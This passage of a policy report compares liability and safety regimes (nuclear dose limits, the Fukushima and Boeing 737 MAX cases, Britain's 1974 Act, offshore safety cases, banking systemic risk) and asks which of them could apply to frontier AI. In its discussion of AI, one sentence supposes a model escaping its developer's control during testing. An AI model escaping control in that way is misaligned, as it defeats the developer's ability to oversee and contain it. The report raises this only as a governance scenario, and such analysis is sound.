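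O'Conner argued that under Illinois law a safety regulation is only evidence of proper care, so a jury could still find that the plant should have done more. American courts usually treat both regulations and industry custom this way, but the judges refused to do so for nuclear plants. They reasoned that custom is a flexible guide, whereas nuclear safety limits leave no margin of error. More importantly, federal law had taken over nuclear safety completely, so the federal limits were the "sole measure" of the duty and a state jury could not impose a different standard.

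The rule works against operators too. A year later another federal appeals court held that the operators of Three Mile Island had breached their duty by releasing more radiation than the limits allowed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995). The residents who sued did not have to argue about what a reasonable operator would have done. They still had to prove that the radiation had made them ill, and the trial judge later dismissed their claims because they had too little evidence that it had.

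A fixed limit gives operators certainty and leaves a technical question to a specialist agency. It also means that victims cannot argue in court that the agency set the limit too high, or that the operator could have reduced the dose further at almost no cost. Plaintiffs in a Florida case told the Eleventh Circuit that Congress had never asked for this, since the liability section of the Act does not mention exposure limits, but they lost. Testimony to the United States Senate in 2002 suggested that Congress might reconsider whether to make this exception to the Act's general reliance on state law. The NRC's solicitor, Cordes (1994), pointed out in *Litigation Report* that the courts have left some room for state law, citing *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Supreme Court allowed state juries to award punitive damages for a radiation injury.

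The NRC has so far avoided the main weakness of a fixed dose limit by also requiring plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 it proposed removing that language but keeping the limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

### Fukushima and the disputed warning

A dose limit helps only with a hazard the regulator has already measured. At Fukushima the hazard was a tsunami larger than any the plant's designers had planned for, and the courts had to decide how seriously the company should have taken a disputed forecast.

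In 2002 a Japanese government research body warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the deep-sea trench off the north-east coast. It put the chance for any particular stretch at about 6% over thirty years. In 2008 a unit of TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, estimated from this assessment that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. The reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for more research and built no new defences. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

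Under Japanese law, TEPCO is strictly liable to residents, with no cap on its liability. Foreseeability mattered mainly for claims against the state and the executives, and judges disagreed about it for years. In 2017 a district court held that the state and TEPCO should have foreseen a 15.7-metre tsunami, according to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017). Three years later the Sendai High Court also found the state negligent, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

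In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because its failure to act had not been shown to have caused the accident. The court reasoned that even if the government had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against the predicted tsunami, an accident would still have been "a substantial possibility", in the words of a report by JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry group. The actual tsunami was larger than the predicted one and came from another direction. One of the four judges dissented.

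Weeks later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, then roughly $95 billion, in a case shareholders had brought on the company's behalf. The court found the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable, which obliged managers to act on it. AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025) reported that the shareholders cited an emergency power source on higher ground as one of the missed precautions.

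The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment on 6 June 2025. It held that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment was not a strong enough basis to oblige managers to start building tsunami defences quickly. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, announced an appeal to the Supreme Court. According to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, he objected that earthquakes and tsunamis still cannot be predicted, so on the court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable for ignoring a prediction.

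Under the Hand formula, a 6% chance over thirty years of an accident costing 13.3 trillion yen is an expected loss of about 800 billion yen. Even if only one such earthquake in ten would have caused a meltdown, and the assessment had only a one-in-four chance of being right, the expected loss would still be 20 billion yen, probably far more than the price of a generator on a hill. On these figures, doubt about the forecast was a good reason to forgo the most expensive defences, but not to forgo all of them. The High Court, however, seems to have been considering a very expensive precaution, halting the plant. CNIC's *News Watch*, published by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, reports that the court stressed how a halt would have affected electricity supplies and prices.

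Prosecutors had declined to charge the executives, but a citizens' panel forced a trial over the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The trial court acquitted three executives in 2019 because it doubted the reliability of the 2002 assessment. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive.

Later rulings have followed the same division. On 22 January 2026, a Supreme Court decision made eight High Court judgments in evacuees' cases final, according to *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026), a list from Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT). In September, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people and again cleared the state, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). TEPCO lost again in the Sendai High Court on 16 October, Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔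 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported.

A foreseeability test can reward managers for not finding out about a risk, or for ordering another study before acting on it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Safety problems could persist while everyone followed the formal procedures. In 2012, a Japanese parliamentary commission reached a similar view, calling the accident man-made and blaming collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government.

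### One failure in a billion flight hours

An aircraft maker needs a certificate for each design before airlines can use it to carry passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, require an airliner's systems to be designed so that the worse a failure's effects would be, the less likely it is to happen.

| Worst effect of the failure | Legal term for how rare it must be | Approximate limit per flight hour |
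|---|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

FAA guidance explains where the last figure comes from. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit of one per 10 million hours equally among them.

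Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one cause, such as ice, can disable both sensors. A separate rule therefore requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

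Software does not fit this method because it doesn't wear out and every copy contains the same mistakes, so a second copy gives no protection against them. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that no practical amount of testing could prove that software fails as rarely as life-critical uses require. Regulators therefore judge how carefully the developer works. The main standard, DO-178C (2011), sorts software into five levels by the worst effect an error could have. The highest level has 71 objectives. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and someone other than the author must verify much of the work. For example, if the software lowers the nose when the speed is low and the flaps are up, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the result.

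Kierans and colleagues argue that these rules helped aviation innovate, because thorough records let regulators audit the work and reduced uncertainty about liability. But a certificate does not protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a pilot's widow sued under state law over the design of the engine in a crashed Cessna, and the appeals court ruled that federal certification did not prevent her claim. The same court had made federal radiation limits the duty of care at Three Mile Island, but it refused to treat aircraft design in the same way.

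### How delegation failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner. US law lets it authorize the manufacturer's own employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. These employees know the design best, but the company they are checking pays their salaries.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

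Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which allows a failure every 100,000 hours. It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within seconds. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the design would have broken the rule against single failures. The US House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) revealed that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

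In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and to review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating work that depends on those assumptions. The law still allows the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers. In 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it restored part of that authority.

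#### What the courts did

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Under Delaware law, directors owe their company a duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor its most important risks. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the court allowed the claim to proceed. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers had no instructions to report safety problems to the directors. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company.

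This duty avoids part of the difficulty in the TEPCO case, because the shareholders did not have to show that the directors could have foreseen a fault in MCAS. But they would have had to prove bad faith at trial, which is much harder than proving carelessness. A board that receives regular safety reports and makes poor decisions about them will usually escape liability.

The criminal case against Boeing was about deceiving the regulator. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, in return for a deferred prosecution. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to prevent further fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department accepted a $1.1 billion agreement with no conviction. The judge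 dismissed the charge that November, writing that he disagreed with the department's decision but had no power to block it. The victims' families asked an appeals court to revive the case. One of the two pilots, the only individual to stand trial, was acquitted in 2022.

In 2021, Boeing accepted liability in the civil cases over the Ethiopian Airlines deaths, and the families gave up their claims to punitive damages. Most of the families settled. In November 2025, the first jury to decide on an amount awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a UN consultant.

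### Which parts would work for AI?

| Feature | Nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rates | Good for pumps and valves, poor for rare natural disasters | Good for hardware, not available for software | Test scores on particular tasks, but no measured rate of catastrophe |
| Stable designs | Reactors run for decades | Significant changes need approval | Developers release new models every few months |
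| Licensing body | NRC in the US | FAA and EASA | No licence needed to train a model in the US, UK or EU |
| Physical containment | Heavy structures at a known site | Damage mostly limited to the aircraft and the ground below | Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them |

Legislatures could create the missing licensing body for AI, but it would have no equivalent of the dose limit to enforce. Aviation's numerical targets would also be hard to transfer, because they came from decades of accident records and tests of parts that fail independently. DO-178C looks closer, since regulators designed it for a product whose failure rate they could not measure. But it relies on tracing each requirement to particular code, and nobody can identify which of the billions of numerical settings produced by training carry out a given requirement. The standard's demands for records and independent checking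 would transfer more easily than its tests.

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, because either could cause more damage than its industry could pay for. They recommend that AI developers record how they dealt with uncomfortable findings and borrow the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They note that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm by third parties if its security was inadequate, and would apply the same principle to AI companies whose systems are misused.

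Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Kierans and colleagues agree that nuclear weapons involve centralized control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, and that none of these fits AI, but reply that they are comparing AI with power stations. This answers only part of the objection, because a power station also has physical limits and a single operator in control.

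*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a more damaging argument. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketing department or a fraudster, so much of the safety has to come from whoever can see how people are using it. If this is right, channelling all liability to the developer would often hold a company liable for harm it could not have prevented, and would relieve deployers who could have prevented it. The argument is weaker where the danger arises before anyone deploys the model, for instance if someone steals it or it escapes the developer's control during testing. In those cases the developer's position is much like a reactor operator's.

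The aviation industry also learns from failures that hurt nobody. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. AI developers could share near misses in a similar way without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

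## What has a general duty to reduce risk achieved in workplaces, chemical plants and offshore oil?

Nuclear and aviation regulators can set numerical limits because each oversees one kind of technology. A regulator responsible for farms, foundries and hospitals cannot write a limit for every danger, so in 1974 Britain imposed one broad duty on nearly every employer. The US has narrower versions, called general duty clauses, which require safe operation in broad terms, alongside or instead of detailed rules.

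### Why Britain stopped relying on detailed rules

In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. In its 1972 report, the committee counted nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. According to *Reflections on Robens*, a new regulation typically took five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Most rules dealt with a particular process and went out of date when the technology changed. Many workplaces had no rules at all. The historian Esbester estimates that about five million people were unprotected in 1970, and *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) gives a range of five to eight million.

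Robens wanted employers and workers to take more responsibility for safety themselves. Critics thought this naive. The writer Patrick Kinnersly called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone pulled together (HSM, *Lesson in safety*, 2022).

Parliament largely followed Robens in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which imposes a duty to do what is reasonably practicable. Section 3 protects people who are not employees, such as neighbours, visitors and passengers. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), prosecutors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the cooling system of a London museum. They could not show that any passer-by had breathed them in, but the Court of Appeal held that they did not need to, because section 3 covers risks to the public, and a risk means only the possibility of danger. The section also covers activities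 that a list of dangerous machines would miss. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under it over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

### How much of the fall in deaths is due to the Act?

| Year | Deaths from accidents at work in Great Britain | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 651 | Employees only |
| 1981 | 495 | All workers |
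| 2005/06 | 217 | All workers |
| 2025/26 | 126 (provisional) | All workers |

The figures from 1981 onwards come from HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The latest is equivalent to 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers. Work-related accidents also killed 104 members of the public in 2025/26.

HSE has credited the 1974 Act with an enormous effect, according to HSM's *British workplaces among safest in the world*. Its former chief statistician was more careful in *What difference did Robens make?* (Spence, 2022), which found that the rate of fatal injuries fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8% a year. But the rate had already been falling by 3.5% a year in the decade before the Robens report, and if that trend had continued, it would still have fallen by nearly 80%. In France, which had no such Act, the rate fell by 4.4% a year, which would produce a fall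 of about 86% over the same period.

Part of the fall also came from people moving out of mines and factories into offices and shops. *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury* (Davies and Jones, 2005) concluded that these changes in occupation largely explained the downward trend in injuries. Spence points out that other large economies changed in similar ways, so this cannot explain why Britain did better than some of them. Britain's rate of fatal injuries is about half the EU average, although it already compared well with other countries before 1974.

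Most of the fall in deaths would therefore probably have happened without the Act. The case for the Act is stronger for non-fatal injuries, which fell by 4% a year from 1986/87, compared with 2.4% in France. Spence concluded that the Act and its regulator had contributed to safety, but could not determine their effect on work-related illness. Illness is the larger problem, since HSE attributes about 13,000 deaths a year to past exposure to dust and chemicals at work.

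### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded. Two other platforms kept pumping oil into the connected pipelines for some time, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

The 1974 Act already applied offshore, so Occidental, which operated Piper Alpha, was under the general duty at the time of the disaster, but prosecutors never charged it. The Department of Energy enforced the duty, although it was also responsible for getting oil out of the North Sea. One of its inspectors had visited the platform the month before the disaster and missed the failings in how workers recorded and handed over maintenance jobs.

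Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Its 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all, according to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*. Inspection moved from the Department of Energy to HSE. Until then, the same rigid rules had applied to every installation, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described. Cullen wanted each operator to show, in a document called a safety case, that its own platform was safe.

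An offshore safety case describes the installation and identifies the ways a major accident could happen, such as a gas leak, a blowout or a collision with a ship. It estimates how likely each is and explains what would prevent or contain it. If gas could reach the living quarters, for example, the operator would have to explain which detectors would sense it, which valves would cut off the supply, how long the walls would withstand a fire and how people would escape. The operator must also show that it has an adequate safety management system and has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

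HSE's specialists assess each safety case and decide whether to accept it. By March 1995 they had sent operators 13 notices of problems that had to be resolved before acceptance, and 575 of problems that might have to be, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Since 30 November 1995 it has been a crime to operate an installation without an accepted safety case. Operators also need acceptance for major changes, and must review the whole safety case at least every five years. HSE now shares the job with an environmental regulator.

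#### Did safety cases make platforms safer?

The 1995 evaluation covered 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after the operators' planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These figures were estimates from the operators' own documents, and some of the work had yet to be done.

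Managers disagreed about what had caused the improvements. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said that the new regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Complying with the safety case rules had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Many managers complained about the paperwork, and owners of drilling rigs doubted that rules prompted by a fire on a production platform made sense for rigs.

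Leaks of oil and gas are a more direct measure, because disasters like Piper Alpha begin with them. HSE recorded 61 major or significant leaks in 2008/09, the fewest since it took over offshore safety, but the number rose to 85 the following year. Between 2004 and 2007 its inspectors visited nearly 100 installations and found that many operators, all with accepted safety cases, had neglected maintenance of safety-critical equipment. No fire or explosion in British waters since Piper Alpha has killed anywhere near as many people, but such disasters are so rare that this is weak evidence.

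### A safety case that missed the danger

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, to investigate. He recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

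BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had finished a safety case for the aircraft less than two years before the crash. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. BAE left many hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified" and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many, according to an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

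The writer of a safety case is trying to show that the system is safe, and can easily overlook evidence that it is not. Offshore operators have to convince a regulator outside the company. The Ministry of Defence owned the Nimrod, needed it in Afghanistan and also approved its safety case. The government set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

### Two American general duty clauses

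#### The workplace clause

Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure their employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses it where no specific rule applies. To win a case, OSHA must prove that:

1. a condition or activity at the workplace presented a hazard;
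2. the employer or its industry recognized the hazard;
3. the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm;
4. a feasible measure would have eliminated or materially reduced it.

British law puts the burden of proof about precautions on the employer. In the US, OSHA has to identify the missing precaution and show that it would have worked.

The second requirement is easiest to meet after somebody has died. In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a citation issued to the marine park after an orca killed a trainer, Dawn Brancheau. The same orca had been involved in a trainer's death in 1991, and SeaWorld had special precautions for handling it, so the company could hardly deny knowing about the danger.

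A general duty is harder to enforce against new dangers. In *Megawest Financial* (1995), OSHA cited the manager of an apartment complex whose staff had faced violence from residents. An administrative judge threw out the citation because OSHA had not proved that the company or its industry recognized such violence as a workplace hazard. The commission that hears OSHA appeals upheld a citation for workplace violence in *Integra Health Management* (2019), but by then a client had stabbed one of the company's workers to death.

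A similar clause for AI developers would have the same weakness. If a new model had a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, the industry would have no experience of it. The regulator could still prove that the developer recognized the danger if the developer's own tests had revealed it, but this would give developers a reason not to run those tests, much as Japanese utilities had a reason not to study tsunamis.

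In July 2025 OSHA proposed to narrow the clause further by no longer enforcing it against known hazards that are "inherent and inseparable" from a professional activity (*Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause*, 2025). The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* describes this as an attempt to reverse the SeaWorld decision and adopt the dissent of Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, who thought it paternalistic to protect people who had chosen dangerous work.

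#### The chemical clause

Congress wrote section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act in 1990, with the Bhopal disaster in mind. It applies to any site that handles extremely hazardous substances, in any quantity, and protects people nearby as well as workers. The owner must identify the hazards of an accidental release using appropriate techniques, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimize the consequences of any release that happens.

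The duty to identify hazards is the main advance on the workplace clause, because an owner who never looked for a danger has already broken the law. But Congress wrote that the duty applies "in the same manner and to the same extent" as the workplace clause. Congress also ruled out using section 112(r) as a basis for compensation claims, so victims have to rely on state tort law. Only the government can enforce the general duty.

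The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also has detailed accident rules for about 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of listed chemicals. The list does not include ammonium nitrate, which exploded at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people. President Obama ordered a review, and the EPA tightened its rules in 2017. It withdrew most of the changes in 2019 under President Trump and tightened the rules again in 2024 under President Biden.

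In February 2026 the EPA proposed to reverse much of the 2024 rule. *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (Mills and Brogdon, 2026) lists the affected requirements, including independent audits, analysis of safer technologies and information for the public. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates savings of about $240 million a year, mostly from no longer requiring some plants to adopt safer technology, and argues that no specific data show that the requirements reduce accidents. Opponents point to continuing accidents, and Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at the regulated sites since 2004. The change was still a proposal in late September 2026.

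In October the EPA finalized a separate delay, which gives sites that could spill hazardous chemicals into rivers and coastal waters until June 2030, instead of June 2027, to prepare response plans (Carter, 2026, *EPA Spill Rule*). The proposal to reverse the 2024 rule would leave the general duty clause unchanged. A broad clause in a statute is harder to remove than detailed regulations because only Congress can repeal it, but an agency can choose not to enforce it.

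### Deepwater Horizon and paying afterwards

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. American offshore operators did not need an accepted safety case. The federal agency that inspected them also leased out the seabed and collected royalties on the oil, a conflict of interest like the one at Britain's Department of Energy before Piper Alpha.

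In September 2014 a federal judge, Carl Barbier, found BP grossly negligent, meaning its conduct was an extreme departure from the care the situation required. Before the blowout, the crew tested whether cement had sealed the well. The pressure readings showed it had not, but BP's supervisors and the rig's crew accepted another explanation for the readings and judged the test a success. Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean, which owned the rig, and 3% to Halliburton, which supplied the cement.

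The finding raised the maximum pollution penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. Barbier later found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the sea, so the maximum total penalty rose from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion penalty. It had already pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion in the criminal case. By 2018 BP put its total costs from the spill at about $65 billion.

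BP had good reason to expect that an accident would be expensive. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the company set aside $1.6 billion to compensate victims and pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act. The blowout still happened, five years after the explosion. The supervisors on the rig believed that the well was sealed, so they did not know they were risking $65 billion. Liability could have helped only by giving BP's management a reason to set up checks that would catch such a mistake.

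After the spill, oil companies jointly paid for equipment that can cap a leaking deep-water well. The cost of BP's accident was presumably one reason, but liability was not the only one, because the government had also halted deep-water drilling for about five months and made drilling permits depend on having such equipment. BP was also unusually able to pay, whereas a smaller company would have gone bankrupt long before it had paid $65 billion. The prospect of bankruptcy weakens the threat of liability in the same way as the cap on nuclear claims.

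### What the broad duty depended on

The same general duty applied on British oil platforms before and after the Piper Alpha disaster. After the disaster, the inspectors worked for a specialist safety regulator, and operators had to convince them that a platform was safe, in a document called a safety case, before producing oil. Australia also adopted safety cases, but in some waters a department of the Northern Territory government approved well designs. In 2009 the Montara well in the Timor Sea blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks. An official inquiry found that the department should not have approved the drilling plan.

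Inspectors also need to be able to stop work before anyone gets hurt. Under the 1974 Act, they can issue a prohibition notice if they believe an activity involves a risk of serious injury. The notice can take effect at once and remains in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it. Refusing a safety case is a stronger version of the same power, because the operator cannot start until it has answered the inspectors' objections.

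Both powers depend on inspectors knowing what is going on. The 1974 Act lets them enter workplaces without a warrant, copy documents and require people to answer questions. Offshore, workers also elect safety representatives, whom the operator must consult when it prepares a safety case. HSE's 1995 evaluation found that 19% of these representatives did not know that management had to consult them.

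## How do banking and online platform laws deal with risks to a whole system?

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, people who had never dealt with it lost their jobs in the recession that followed. Even if Lehman could have paid them, they could not have sued it in negligence, because their losses were purely economic and hardly anyone could prove that they would have kept their job without Lehman's mistakes. Lawmakers responded by giving banks extra duties that regulators enforce. The EU later imposed duties about "systemic risk" on large online platforms, then used the same term in its AI Act.

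### How trouble spreads between banks

In finance, systemic risk is a risk to the system as a whole, such as the risk that so many banks stop lending or making payments that the wider economy suffers. Suppose Banks A, B and C each own assets worth $100 million and owe $95 million, so a loss of more than $5 million would make any of them insolvent. Bank B has lent $12 million to Bank A. If A fails and repays only half, B loses $6 million and fails too, which economists call contagion. Bank C has lent A nothing, but it owns $60 million of the same kind of bonds as A. If A sells its bonds in a hurry and their price falls by 10%, C also loses $6 million and fails because of this common exposure.

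Governments are afraid to let some banks fail because those banks are too large or too closely connected to others. People who lend to a bank that is "too big to fail" expect the government to rescue it, so they worry less about the risks it takes, which lets it take more.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a standard written by an international group of bank regulators, points out that banks can act rationally in their own interest and still leave the system worse off. Ordinary reasonable care is therefore a poor test for this kind of risk. A careful manager at one bank might well sell bonds whose price is falling, and the sale could still ruin another bank that holds the same bonds.

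### How regulators score the largest banks

The Basel Committee gives each large bank a score in five categories, which count equally. The right-hand column gives scores for an imaginary bank.

| Category | What regulators measure, with its weight in the total | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and foreign liabilities (10% each) | 200 |
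| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities issued (6.67% each) | 250 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients and payments handled (6.67% each), securities underwritten and trading volume (3.33% each) | 400 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | 350 |

For each measure, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000. The imaginary bank has 3% of the total exposures, so it scores 300 for size. Its overall score is the average of its scores in the five categories, which is also 300.

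A bank that scores 130 or more is a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The extra amount starts at 1% of the bank's assets, weighted by their riskiness, and rises with each further 100 points. The imaginary bank would need 1.5%. The 2025 list had 29 banks. According to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*, Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a level that year, and Deutsche Bank moved down one.

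The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so a cautious bank and a reckless one can get the same score. Regulators therefore don't have to estimate the probability of an event that has rarely happened, which is the main difficulty with the Hand formula. But choosing the weights still requires judgment. The Committee capped the substitutability score at 500 after finding that it affected some banks more than intended.

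Two bank failures in March 2023 showed the limits of the list. Silicon Valley Bank was not on it, but the US government used an emergency power for systemic risks to protect all its depositors. Credit Suisse was on it and met its capital requirements, but customers withdrew their money so quickly that the Swiss government arranged a takeover backed by public funds.

### MetLife and the meaning of a threat

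Insurers and other financial companies can also endanger the system. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US regulators, place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if its "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. Congress listed ten factors for FSOC to consider, including the company's debts and its ties to other large firms, but did not say how much weight to give each one.

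FSOC designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014 by nine votes to one, after twelve meetings with the company and more than 21,000 pages of submissions. MetLife sued. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation, mainly because FSOC had not followed its own published guidance.

FSOC had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it instead assumed that the company was in distress and considered only what would happen next. It argued that estimating the likelihood of distress would set a "falsely precise" threshold. The Basel Committee had also left this likelihood out when assessing banks, but had said so openly. FSOC insisted that it had never changed its position, so the judge held that it could not have given good reasons for the change.

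The guidance also defined a threat as something severe enough to do "significant damage on the broader economy". FSOC added up what other firms had at stake, such as $30.6 billion in one type of MetLife security, without estimating how much they would lose. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". FSOC also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which creditors could seize if MetLife failed to pay. It argued that selling the collateral quickly could push down prices and hurt other investors, as with Bank C. Losses could plausibly spread this way, but FSOC did not estimate how large they would be.

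Her other ground was that FSOC had deliberately ignored the cost to MetLife, which the company estimated at billions of dollars. She did not find that MetLife was safe, and FSOC might have won with a better-reasoned decision. *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, described the ruling as a guide for other designated companies that wanted to sue. They did not need to sue, because FSOC lifted their designations itself. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, and by the end of that year no insurer or other non-bank company remained under this kind of supervision.

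The dispute over the definition continued. In 2019 FSOC rewrote its guidance to require estimates of likelihood and cost, and in 2023, under a new administration, it removed both requirements. A bank can calculate its Basel score from published figures, but a company in MetLife's position could not know whether it counted as a threat until FSOC voted. Designation requires the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair.

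### What the extra duties require

Capital protects other firms whether or not a bank's managers are careful. If Bank B had held $7 million of capital instead of $5 million, it would have survived Bank A's default. The largest US banks must also write a resolution plan, often called a living will, which explains how the authorities could close the bank without a public rescue. A recovery plan covers an earlier stage, when the bank is in trouble but could still save itself, for example by selling a business.

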